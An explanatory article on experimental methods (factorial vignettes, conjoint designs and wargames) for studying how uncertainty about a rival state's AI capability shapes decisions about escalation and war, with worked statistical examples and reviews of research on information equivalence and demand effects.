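# Experiments on how uncertainty about a rival's AI capability affects strategic decisions

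## Why use experiments to study decisions about a rival's AI?

Governments plan for rival states without fully knowing what those rivals can do, and artificial intelligence (AI) capability is unusually hard for outsiders to measure. Researchers in a small field study how this uncertainty affects decisions about war, arms racing and cooperation. They randomly vary the information participants get about a rival in an invented scenario, then compare the participants' decisions.

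In a typical decision, two nuclear-armed states are at odds over a smaller country, and a leader on one side has to respond to the other side's latest move. In one version of the briefing, intelligence officers report that the rival has built AI into its military and government about as far as the leader's own state has. In the other, they report that the rival uses AI but that nobody knows how much or how well. The forces on each side, the rival's behaviour and the leader's goals stay the same. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes a 2023 wargame built around this contrast. Scholars of international security have reached opposite conclusions about whether a leader who doesn't know the rival's AI capability would act differently from one who does.

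### What a leader may not know

"We don't know how good their AI is" can mean several things. The simplest is that we don't know how well the rival's best models find software flaws, read satellite images or plan a campaign. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that Chinese organisations run models they do not release, so outsiders have a limited view of what those models can do.

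Good AI models do not by themselves make an army strong. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likens AI to electricity, which matters because of what it powers. A leader may therefore know roughly what a rival's models can do and still have no idea how deeply its officers have built them into early warning, targeting or command. According to The Cipher Brief, a lead of some months in models means almost nothing on the battlefield, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology.

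Even a leader who knew both could not be sure how the systems would affect an actual war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that some analysts worry AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superhuman AI would struggle to overcome. Spying on the rival could not resolve this uncertainty, because the rival does not know the answer either.

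A state could know everything about a rival's AI and still not know whether the rival intends to use it to dominate others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats this uncertainty about intent as the most important unknown in one route to war. It argues that a country on course for a decisive AI advantage could take visible steps to limit how it uses that advantage, and that a modest rise in its adversaries' confidence in its restraint might be enough to stop them from attacking first.

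An experimenter has to choose which of these unknowns to vary. If a briefing describes the rival's AI only as "unknown", participants have to guess at all of them.

### Why outsiders cannot easily find out

Inspectors can count planes and missiles. AI, as Rendall and colleagues note, is not easily counted, and the tests people use to assess it are imprecise and often wrong. An intelligence service can try to count hardware instead, but that is also difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 megawatts. Some aircraft carriers have reactors in the same range, so a state might generate the power away from the public grid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists infrared satellite images, inspections and stray social media posts as ways to find undeclared sites,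 but warns that a well-guarded or underwater site could escape inspectors. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), an ordinary industrial building is easier to use as cover than the seabed or a mine, since equipment arrives in ordinary shipments and the staff attract no notice.

Even a perfect count of chips would miss progress in methods. The standard example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending far less than American developers needed for comparable systems. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) reports that senior officials from two US administrations said they were surprised. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares the episode to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which rivals also failed to anticipate.

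A rival's AI capability is hard to judge partly because of how the technology works. The same model can fail a task when it reasons briefly and solve it when its operators let it compute for longer, so its limits are hard to find even for people with direct access to it. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI study by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), makes this point and adds that researchers inside a small data centre might make a scientific advance that an adversary has essentially no way to see. Governments may also lie about their progress. AI Frontiers considers a world in which states sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A leading state in that world has good reason to understate its progress.

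### Why history does not settle the question

Researchers use experiments partly because there have been almost no real crises between nuclear powers that both relied on advanced AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect the risk of nuclear war. The study of cyber weapons is older but has the same problem. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, could find no large collection of cases in which one state attacked another's nuclear command systems, and governments would probably keep the technical details of any such attack secret. Records of what leaders believed are scarcely better, because officials seldom write down how likely they think something is, and the most important judgements tend to stay classified.

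More cases and open archives would be of limited help, because leaders' beliefs about a rival's strength are correlated with their hostility towards it. A leader who distrusts a neighbour is apt to assume the worst about its technology and also to favour a hard response. States may also have strategic reasons for secrecy. In the model in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014), they may arm in secret so that others face the shift in power only once it is complete. If so, the rivals whose capabilities are least known will include some of the most dangerous ones, and leaders may treat them harshly simply because they are dangerous.

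A hypothetical example shows how much a historical comparison can mislead. Twenty leaders each choose a response to a crisis, from 1 (a diplomatic note) to 6 (a major attack). Ten are hawks, who would choose 4 if they knew the rival's AI capability and 5 if they did not. Ten are doves, who would choose 2 if they knew and 3 if they did not. Not knowing therefore raises every leader's response by one point. Suppose the hawks tend to face the secretive rivals, so that eight hawks and two doves are uninformed, while two hawks and eight doves are informed. The uninformed leaders would average 4.6 and the informed ones 2.4. A historian who compared the two groups would find a gap of 2.2 points, more than twice the true effect, because the uninformed group contains more hawks.

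### What random assignment adds

An experimenter breaks this link by using something like a coin toss to decide who gets which briefing. The randomly assigned information is the treatment, and people who receive a baseline version instead form the control group. In the opening example, the control group learns that the rival's AI matches their own. Each leader, hawk or dove, is equally likely to land in either group. If each group has five hawks and five doves, the invented leaders average 4 without the information and 3 with it, and the one-point gap is the true effect.

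The quantity that the experimenter is after is the average treatment effect, the mean difference in outcome that the treatment causes across the people studied. Write Y(unknown) for the response a person would give without knowledge of the rival's AI and Y(known) for the response the same person would give with it. Then

average treatment effect = mean of [Y(unknown) − Y(known)].

Nobody can observe both terms for one person at one moment, since each leader faces the crisis either informed or uninformed. Random assignment gets around this by using each group to estimate what the other would have done in its place. The estimate is right only on average, over many possible random assignments. If chance put seven of the ten hawks in the uninformed group, the gap would be 1.8 points, and such an imbalance is not rare with twenty people. Larger samples make it less likely.

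Researchers mostly deliver the treatment through vignettes or wargames. A vignette is a short written scenario that a person reads before answering questions. In a wargame, players take roles in a simulated conflict and make decisions as it unfolds, often over several rounds. Schneider and colleagues prefer games for nuclear crises because players can spend hours in the scenario and argue with one another much as a cabinet would, and because the arguments leave a record of why a team made its choices. Vignettes take minutes, so researchers can give them to many more people.

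Before such experiments, claims about AI and war were based largely on reasoning. CSIS complained that writers on the subject had relied on literature reviews, imagined futures and illustrative games without testing their hypotheses about escalation (a move to a more intense or dangerous level of conflict).

### Three predictions

Schneider and colleagues drew three competing hypotheses from older work on new military technology and tested them on cyber weapons. All three also apply to AI, and they differ on how ignorance affects a leader.

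The most pessimistic view is that uncertainty breeds fear, and fear leads to early attack. Lonergan, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, describes deterrence as combining credible threats with assurances so that an adversary refrains from some unwanted act. Between nuclear powers, the threat rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains that this has kept the peace because, if both sides' weapons can survive a first strike, near-certain retaliation deters either from attacking. A counterforce attack could remove that ability to retaliate, since it targets the enemy's military forces, especially its nuclear weapons and their command systems. A leader who cannot rule out that a rival's AI has made such an attack feasible may decide to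 launch nuclear weapons before they can be destroyed.

Fear of an imminent blow can lead a state to strike first, which is called pre-emption. Fear can also lead to preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Debs and Monteiro show with a formal model that when everyone can see a state's military investments, the threat of preventive war deters large and rapid shifts in power, and peace holds. When states can hide their investments, adversaries may strike without conclusive evidence of any. The temptation to attack should depend on how suddenly AI brings an advantage. Pruet and colleagues imagine a state that is permanently behind. It loses more by attacking than by waiting if the leader's gains come gradually, but attacking starts to look like the smaller loss if those gains come abruptly and bring decisive advantage.

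Fear can do harm even without leading to a deliberate strike. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to make itself safer leave its rivals less secure, and they respond in kind. A government worried about its command system might put forces on alert, let lower commanders launch on their own authority, or automate the launch decision. Each step eases the pressure to shoot first but makes an accidental war more likely.

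The opposite prediction is that an attacker's own uncertainty will make it cautious, since a failed disarming strike on a nuclear power would be suicidal. Horowitz gives the example of mobile missile launchers. The attacker must track all of them at once, pass on their locations and hit them before they move, against an enemy who is trying to hide. So much could go wrong that a leader is likely to hesitate. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025) reviews a book by Edward Geist, who goes further and expects AI to increase uncertainty. Deepfakes, false signals and radar deception would form what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", and total awareness of the battlefield would remain unattainable. On this view, a nuclear power can be fairly safe even if it knows little about its rival's AI.

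Uncertainty about the quality of a rival's AI can make a state fearful, because the rival might be able to disarm it, but also cautious, because the rival might be able to defeat its attack. Theory alone does not determine which concern will weigh more with frightened leaders in a crisis, and this is a large part of the case for experiments.

The remaining prediction is that the danger comes instead from leaders who are confident but wrong. Horowitz expects this danger to be greatest early in a technology's life, when people believe it works better than it does. A government might then trust its AI surveillance too much and take risks in a crisis. Security professionals can be overconfident too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) draws on more than 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials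 rated 90 percent likely were true 58 percent of the time. These were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, and real decisions get more thought, so the figure measures intuition rather than policy. But intuition this overconfident is a poor starting point for judging a rival's secret algorithms.

If this prediction is right, more information does not always calm tensions. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty about an opponent promotes peace when the evidence justifies it, but that leaders who exaggerate the precision of what they know can make war more likely.

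The predictions also differ in how an experiment can test them. People who are told nothing about the rival's AI should choose harsher responses than people who know it matches their own if fear dominates, and milder responses if caution dominates. Misplaced certainty is harder to detect with that comparison, since neither group has been told that it has an advantage. A researcher would need to give some participants an apparent advantage or measure how confident they are. An average treatment effect close to zero would not show that ignorance has no effect, because it could equally result from half the participants responding more harshly out of fear and the other half holding back.

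## How does a factorial vignette isolate the effect of information about a rival?

A briefing about a rival's AI conveys at least two things: how good the AI probably is and how sure the analysts are. If one group reads that the rival's AI matches their own and another reads that nobody knows how good it is, the groups may differ in both respects. A factorial vignette experiment separates the effects of the two. People judge a short scenario in which the researcher randomly varies several features, called factors, in combination. The values a factor can take are its levels.

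### Building the scenario

Researchers choose factors based on the predictions they are testing. To find out whether ignorance in itself makes leaders more aggressive, they need to vary how confident analysts are in their estimate of the rival's capability. They also need to vary the estimate, because readers who get no estimate will make one up. With two levels of each factor, the key passage might read: "Our agencies judge that Country B's military AI is about equal to ours. They have low confidence in this judgement." Other participants would read "well ahead of" instead of "about equal to", "high" instead of "low", or both.

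A crossed design needs one version of the scenario for every combination of levels, which here makes four. Each added two-level factor doubles that number. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, crossed seven two-level factors and got 128 versions of each scenario, which was manageable only because the respondents were language models. At 200 people per version, a human study of one such scenario would need 25,600 participants.

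A computer then assigns each participant one of the four versions at random, with equal probability. The rest of the text is identical in every version. If the low-confidence version also mentioned that Country B had expelled inspectors, researchers couldn't tell whether the low confidence or the expulsion had affected participants' answers.

The researcher also has to check that participants took the information in, usually by asking later what the briefing said. If a fifth of them miss the key sentence, a 15-point effect on those who read it shrinks to 12 points overall. Even so, it is safer to keep all the participants and report the effect of receiving the text, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. Dropping those who fail the check can bias the comparison, because the treatment may affect who passes. If a vague briefing is harder to remember, for example, the low-confidence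 group would keep only its most careful readers while the high-confidence group would keep nearly everyone, and the two groups would no longer be alike. A researcher who wants to screen out careless readers can do so before the treatment.

Finally, participants choose a response, perhaps from an ordered list that runs from a diplomatic note to a major attack. The researcher might then calculate the share who choose a forceful option. This share is easy to read, but it doesn't show shifts among the forceful options or among the milder ones. The researcher should decide in advance which options count as forceful, since otherwise it is easy to pick the cut-off that gives the most striking result.

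### Main effects and interactions

The following numbers are invented. Eight hundred people take part, with 200 reading each version, and each cell shows the share of those 200 who choose a forceful response.

| Estimate of the rival's AI | High confidence | Low confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Ahead | 45% | 65% | 20 points |

Low confidence raises the share by 10 points when the rival seems equal and by 20 points when it seems to be ahead. The statistician Frank Yates, whose definitions *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) reviews, defined the main effect of a factor as the average of these separate effects. Write P for the share in each cell:

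main effect of low confidence = ½ × {[P(equal, low) − P(equal, high)] + [P(ahead, low) − P(ahead, high)]} = ½ × (10 + 20) = 15 points.

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other:

interaction = [P(ahead, low) − P(ahead, high)] − [P(equal, low) − P(equal, high)] = 20 − 10 = 10 points.

Some textbooks halve the interaction. That halves its standard error too, so the conclusion stays the same.

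The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray from the truth by chance. For a share p among n people, the squared standard error is p(1 − p)/n. The interaction adds and subtracts the shares in all four cells, so its squared standard error is the sum of the four cells' squared standard errors, which gives a standard error of about 6.8 points. The main effect is half of a similar sum, so its standard error is about 3.4 points. The estimated main effect of 15 points is more than four times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 22 points, which in this invented study supports the fear explanation over the caution one.

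The interval for the interaction runs from about −3 to 23 points, so the study does not detect an interaction at the usual threshold. That result does not show that confidence matters equally whether the rival is level or ahead, because the data are consistent both with equal effects and with an interaction larger than the main effect. A large interaction would matter for policy because it would mean that poor intelligence is most dangerous for a state that already thinks it is losing the race.

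Most researchers would compute these figures with a regression that has a term for each factor and one for their product. If "equal" and "high" are coded as zero, the coefficient on low confidence is 10 points, which is the effect when the rival is equal. Readers can easily mistake this for the main effect, which is 15 points.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two groups with true shares p₁ and p₂, the usual 5 percent threshold and 80 percent power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

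n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing 40 percent from 60 percent takes about 95 people per group, while distinguishing 40 from 50 takes about 385, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed. An interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, so detecting one of equal size also takes four times as many people. If the true interaction in the example were 10 points, a study with 800 participants would detect it less than a third of the time, and reaching 80 percent power would take about 2,900 participants.

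### More factors at once

Real intelligence reports vary in more than two ways, and may cover the rival's chips, its military's use of AI, its record of aggression and the source of the information. A conjoint experiment is a factorial design with many factors, used to estimate how much each one affects choices. Participants see a profile made up of one randomly drawn level of each factor. They often choose between two profiles shown side by side. This suits studies of elections better than studies of crises, so a researcher studying crises might instead ask for a response to one profile at a time. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto brought the method into political science in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* because a classical survey experiment changes a whole package of information at once and so cannot identify which part mattered.

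With six factors of three levels each there are 729 possible profiles, and most studies cannot fill them all. They don't need to. Each level still appears in about a third of the profiles, mixed with every sort of company, and the researcher averages over that company. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) sets out the resulting quantity, the average marginal component effect. In words,

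AMCE of level ℓ against level ℓ₀ = average over a of [Ȳ(ℓ, a) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, a)],

where a is a combination of all the other attributes, drawn from their joint distribution, and Ȳ is the mean response that a profile would get. To look for interactions, a researcher computes the same average only within profiles that share a level of some other attribute, as *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains.

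The average effect in a conjoint study depends on how often the researcher shows each combination. In the invented example, low confidence has an effect of 15 points because half the scenarios describe a rival that is ahead. If respondents' views stayed the same, the effect would be 19 points with the rival ahead in 90 percent of scenarios and 11 points with it ahead in only 10 percent.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a factorial vignette in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The experiment varied features of the AI that officers would work with. Officers had more trust in AI that served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and came under international oversight. The experiment did not vary what officers knew about a rival, but a researcher could use the same method to find out which gaps in an intelligence report worry officers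 most.

### What people read into "unknown"

Participants may form different beliefs about the rival even when the rest of the vignette is worded identically. Suppose a researcher leaves out the estimate and compares a rival whose AI equals our own with one whose AI is unknown, much as in the 2023 CSIS wargame. Many participants who read "unknown" may picture a rival that is ahead.

Suppose, using the invented numbers, that half of the unknown group imagines an equal rival, half imagines one that is ahead, and everyone responds as people with a low-confidence estimate would. Then 52.5 percent choose force (the average of 40 percent for an equal rival and 65 percent for one that is ahead), compared with 30 percent in the known group. Only 10 points of this 22.5-point gap come from lower confidence about an equal rival. The other 12.5 arise because half the group imagines a rival that is ahead.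 Attributing the whole gap to uncertainty would make its effect look more than twice as large as it is.

Because states may arm in secret, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, participants who read that B's AI capability is "unknown" may assume that B is more secretive and more hostile as well as stronger. These assumptions would all make force more likely, so a finding that ignorance makes people aggressive needs more scrutiny than a finding that it makes them cautious. Other participants may guess that nobody has seen B's AI because B has little capability.

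Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the general condition that such a contrast violates. Information equivalence is the requirement that a treatment change beliefs only about the thing it is meant to vary. Let Z be the version of the text (0 or 1) and B a participant's beliefs about the background of the scenario, such as the rival's aims. Then information equivalence requires

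B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every participant.

The vignette's text must affect the choice only by changing the belief under study. Economists who study information experiments use the same logic. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) warns against using "no information" as the comparison, because the groups then differ in whether they have information as well as in what it is. Leaving AI out of the control briefing causes a further problem. Reading that a rival's AI capability is unknown prompts people to think about AI, but people whose briefing never mentions AI may not think about it. The two groups may therefore respond differently even though neither knows the rival's capability.

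Dafoe and colleagues tested how serious the problem is using a well-known experiment on democracy and war. In July 2015 they surveyed 3,080 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read that a country was about to build a nuclear bomb, and the researchers randomly described it as a democracy or not. They then asked participants about ten background features of the country ten years earlier, such as its religion, wealth and trade with the United States. In the basic version, the description changed people's beliefs about all ten features, mostly in the direction one would expect from real countries. For example, participants inferred that a democracy was more likely to be rich, Christian and an American ally.

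Dafoe and colleagues found that only 14 percent of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed showed any awareness of this problem. But in their own test, people were less willing to attack a democracy in every version of the scenario, and the effect was slightly larger in the version with the best-balanced beliefs.

Whether such inferences are a flaw depends on the question. They are part of the answer if a government wants to know what officials do when analysts admit ignorance, since officials will draw them too, but they confound a test of whether uncertainty itself leads to escalation. The distinction matters for policy because even a rough public estimate of the rival's capability could calm people who turn aggressive on the assumption that an unknown rival is ahead, but it would do much less if uncertainty itself makes them aggressive.

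### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to give every participant the same best estimate and vary the width of the range around it. Every participant might read that B's AI is most likely level with their own. One group would also read that analysts put it between six months behind and six months ahead, while the other would read a range of two years either way. Participants then don't have to invent a level themselves, which is the main problem with telling them that B's capability is "unknown".

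Widening the range around the same best estimate still changes the danger. Suppose B could carry out a disarming strike only if its AI were at least a year ahead. That is impossible under the narrow range, but has a 25 percent probability under the wide range if every value is equally likely. A participant who responds to that possibility is responding to uncertainty, as the fear hypothesis predicts. But a participant who sees "two years ahead" and adopts it as the new best guess is responding to a higher estimate of B's capability. Both may choose the same response, so researchers cannot distinguish them by that choice alone. Participants may also distrust a neat, symmetrical range for something as hard to observe as secret software.

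A researcher can also state the rival's intentions in every version, such as that B wants to keep its present borders and has no plan to attack. Dafoe and colleagues call this covariate control. In their experiment, it reduced the differences in beliefs about features the text specified, such as alliances and trade, but almost never removed them, and large differences remained in beliefs about religion, race and wealth. Stating B's intentions may therefore do little to control beliefs about B's strength. A general request to treat the scenario as abstract did not help.

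Adding more detail doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it makes the scenario harder to believe. If the scenario describes a state that hides everything about its AI but certainly has peaceful aims, participants may ignore the assurance or imagine an unusual country that fits. Extra detail can also make unwanted inferences stronger. In the democracy experiment, placing the country in the Middle East would give participants more reason to infer "mostly Muslim" from "not a democracy", because the two go together more closely there than in the world as a whole. And if real ignorance is dangerous largely because it breeds suspicion about intentions, an experiment that rules out suspicion will underestimate the danger.

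Measuring beliefs after the treatment shows whether the other remedies have worked. The researcher asks each participant for a best guess of B's level, the chance that B is more than a year ahead, and how hostile B seems. The best guess and perceived hostility should be similar across the confidence conditions, while the perceived chance of a large lead should rise as the range widens. Questions about features the briefing could not have altered, such as B's conduct ten years ago, serve as placebo tests, since any difference in the answers must come from participants' inferences about B. If the beliefs that should be similar are balanced, the researcher can also use the measurements to better estimate the size of the effect. Suppose the low-confidence text makes 60 percent of participants doubt an estimate they would not otherwise have doubted. A 15-point effect of the text then implies an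 effect of 15/0.6 = 25 points among those participants.

Measuring beliefs can diagnose the problem but not fix it. A small study may lack the statistical power to detect a difference in beliefs. Belief questions asked before the choice may influence it, and if they are asked afterwards, people may adjust their stated beliefs to justify what they chose. Dafoe and colleagues randomised the order and found no relevant order effects, which is reassuring for public surveys about democracies. A researcher who does find a difference cannot simply correct for it by comparing people with the same stated beliefs, because the treatment helped to determine who holds which belief. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) points out that an emotional reaction does no harm if it affects choices only by changing beliefs. But if the word "unknown" frightens people into a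 forceful response without changing their beliefs, a belief question will not detect the effect.

Dafoe and colleagues' most effective remedy was to write an accident into the story, which they call an embedded natural experiment. In their scenario, an officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president survives and the democracy continues, and in the other the president dies and the army takes over. Whether the president survives a shooting is weak evidence about a country's religion or trade, so readers drew far fewer conclusions about them.

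A similar story would work for AI. Every participant could read that a new satellite was due to photograph B's data centres. In one version, it reaches orbit and the analysts become confident in their estimate. In the other, a faulty booster destroys it at launch and they remain unsure of the same estimate. Because B did not cause the ignorance, readers have less reason to think it secretive or hostile. They might still suspect sabotage, or know that photographs show little about the quality of algorithms. A surviving president may also attract sympathy for reasons unrelated to democracy, so Dafoe and colleagues wrote a mirror-image scenario in which a dictator's death brings democracy, and got a similar estimate. Researchers on AI could vary the accident too. The result would still apply to ignorance caused by bad luck, whereas governments mostly face ignorance caused by a rival's secrecy.

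### One briefing or several?

In the examples so far, each person reads one version and the researcher compares different people, which is a between-subjects design. In a within-subjects design, each person responds to more than one version and the researcher compares that person's own answers. Someone who always leans towards force then adds little noise, because the researcher looks only at how their answer changes between versions.

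Asking each person both versions of a question can make estimates much more precise. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalysed a survey of about 450 people who stated their support for spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. Using both answers gave a standard error of 0.033 on a three-point scale, compared with 0.070 using only the first answers. Matching that precision with first answers alone would have required more than four times as many people.

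The risk is carryover, when the first version influences the response to the second. Liu and Zhang show that, with τ as the average treatment effect, the combined estimate tends towards

τ + δ/2,

where δ is the difference in average carryover between the two orders. Carryover does no harm if it is equal in both. For knowledge about a rival, it probably isn't. Someone who first reads that B's AI equals their own and then has to imagine that nobody knows will find it hard to forget "equal". Someone who starts with "unknown" has no such anchor to carry forward. Suppose the true effect of "unknown" is 20 points, and remembering "equal" lowers responses to the unknown briefing by 8. The first answers would then show a gap of 20 points, the second answers 12, and the combined estimate would be 16. A statistical test for carryover is little protection, since Liu and Zhang find that it generally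 has less power than the test for the treatment effect itself. They advise researchers to argue from the subject matter that carryover is equal, and to report how large a difference would overturn their result.

Evidence on how much repeated questions distort answers has shifted somewhat. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six studies and found little or no bias. Partly to check this, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six experiments on 13,163 American adults. Asking people twice shrank effects by about 20 percent on average and roughly halved the standard errors. In the designs where people saw both versions, effects shrank by 15 percent on average, which could have been chance.

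If both overall averages carried over to the invented study, the repeated design would understate a 15-point effect by 3 points but cut its standard error from 3.4 to 1.7. The typical total error would be about 3.4 points with either design. With 200 participants instead of 800, the repeated design would be clearly more accurate, with a typical error of 4.5 points against 6.8. It is therefore most useful when participants are scarce, as with the British Members of Parliament whom Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, recruited for experiments on automated nuclear threats. A study of the general public can usually recruit enough people to show each person only one version. Researchers can also combine the designs by showing everyone two versions in random order and reporting the first answers separately, since these form an ordinary between-subjects experiment.

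### Do participants tell researchers what they want to hear?

A person who reads two briefings that differ only in the word "high" or "low" can easily guess what the study is about. Participants who guess the hypothesis may try to confirm it, which researchers call a demand effect. In a study of AI and escalation, they might choose force after the low-confidence briefing because they think the researchers expect it.

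Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested the worry by giving the hypothesis away. Across five surveys with more than 12,000 participants, they repeated five well-known experiments, among them a version of the one on democracy and war, and told a random subset what they expected to find. The quantity of interest was

demand effect = treatment effect among people who knew the hypothesis − treatment effect among people who did not hear it.

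On the usual account this should be positive, but it was close to zero. Only 33 percent of participants who weren't told the hypothesis could pick it from a list afterwards, and in two of the experiments, stating it explicitly raised that share by just 14 and 19 percentage points. Many participants were paying too little attention to help confirm the hypothesis, even if they had wanted to.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. The bonus increased the effect of democracy on support for war by 14 points among Mechanical Turk workers, but had no detectable effect in a sample from the survey company Qualtrics. Some people can evidently produce a demand effect when paid to, but they don't seem to do so unprompted. On a pessimistic reading of the data, the bias might reach two or three points. A bias that size would matter little for the 15-point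 effect in the invented example, but it could account for most of a 4-point effect.

The findings of Jordan and colleagues support the same conclusion. If people who answer twice were trying to please the researcher, effects should have grown, but on average they shrank. A more likely explanation is that some participants try to stay consistent with their earlier answer, although the evidence is only suggestive.

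This reply is strongest for anonymous online surveys. The classic worry about demand effects came from laboratory experiments, where participants meet researchers in person and pick up subtle cues. An officer who answers in a seminar room, in front of colleagues and an instructor who has written about the dangers of AI, is closer to that situation than to an anonymous online survey.

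## How is a wargame turned into an experiment?

Most wargames are exploratory. Their organisers want to find out what might happen, so they let the players take the story in unplanned directions. Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, is a well-documented example. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

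Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among projects and chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of. Teams commit to their choices without seeing one another's, and can keep some of their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using scores for each team's military, cyber and diplomatic power and often a roll of the dice. The games build towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

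In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from developing the technology. Teams agreed to slow down or develop it jointly in only a few games, and they often broke those agreements. They constantly stole each other's models and algorithms. No team delayed its most advanced system because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried that an AI race could lead to direct war between states.

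The runner-up's attack is the preventive attack that theorists fear, so it is a useful warning. But these games cannot show what caused it, because the organisers did not randomly vary anything, such as how much the runner-up knew about the leader's progress. The players also chose what to keep secret, so hostility could explain both the secrecy and the attacks, as it can in historical cases.

The design may also have made some outcomes more likely. The organisers set victory conditions and made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality. The three facilitators had helped design the game and differed somewhat in how they judged players' actions. They later supplied the evidence, partly from memory, because they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. "Quite a few" is therefore an impression that can't be converted into a rate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge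 most of these limits and describe the game as mainly a teaching tool.

In an experimental wargame, researchers run the same scenario repeatedly and assign one or more conditions at random. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) adds that researchers must be able to change one condition at a time, record what players do, and avoid nudging them towards the expected result. Meeting these demands usually makes a game less realistic or less engaging. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) calls this trade-off among analytical value, realism and engagement the wargamer's trilemma.

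Exploratory games are still a good source of hypotheses. To follow up on Intelligence Rising, a researcher could start every game with China one step behind and randomize whether the Chinese team learns how close the American team is to finishing.

### Who plays the other side?

In a one-sided game, players respond to events in a scenario and nobody plays the adversary. In a two-sided game, the adversary is a live person or team. In a 1.5-sided game, players face an opponent without knowing that the researchers scripted its moves in advance. Usage varies, and Reddie, Booth and colleagues call games with a scripted adversary one-sided.

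With a live opponent, every move after the first depends on what happened before. Suppose some teams know the rival's AI equals their own, while others don't know how good it is. In the first round, both groups face the same situation, so apart from chance, any difference in their choices comes from the information. But if the uninformed teams act more harshly, their opponents will probably retaliate more often, and by the second round the two groups will face different situations.

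To see how this affects the results, suppose that 60 percent of uninformed teams and 40 percent of informed teams escalate in round one. Opponents retaliate against 80 percent of the teams that escalated and 20 percent of those that didn't. In round two, 70 percent of the teams that suffered retaliation escalate, compared with 30 percent of the rest, whatever they know about the rival's AI. The information therefore has no direct effect in round two, but 52 percent of uninformed teams escalate and only 48 percent of informed teams do, because more of the uninformed teams suffered retaliation.

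The information caused that gap, but only through its effect on retaliation, so the gap is not evidence that ignorance still frightened people in round two. Comparing only the teams that suffered retaliation would not reliably correct for this, because the information helped determine which teams those were.

Scripting the opponent's moves solves the problem by treating every team the same way. If the scripted rival always retaliates, the gap in round two disappears. But the script also removes the cycle of retaliation, which may be how a small difference in fear grows into a war. A scripted rival also cannot bluff about its AI, reveal some of it to deter an attack, or notice and exploit the other side's ignorance.

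Scripts can also make a game less believable. A team that offers talks and then suffers the same attack as a team that fired missiles may conclude that its choices don't matter. Reddie, Booth and colleagues see this weakness in the International Crisis Wargame, a game about cyber attacks on nuclear command systems, because nothing players do in the first round changes the second. Even with a script, later moves aren't fully comparable, because players remember their earlier choices. A team that has already attacked, for example, may feel committed to carrying on. The first move therefore remains the cleanest measure of how the information affected decisions.

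Some researchers ask players for only one move. A one-move game is short and produces a single clear outcome, but it can't show whether a crisis would have calmed down afterwards. Games with several rounds can, but if players know which round is the last, they can attack in it without fear of revenge. Ending the game at a random point would prevent that, but it is awkward when participants have only booked an afternoon.

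### Countries, options and umpires

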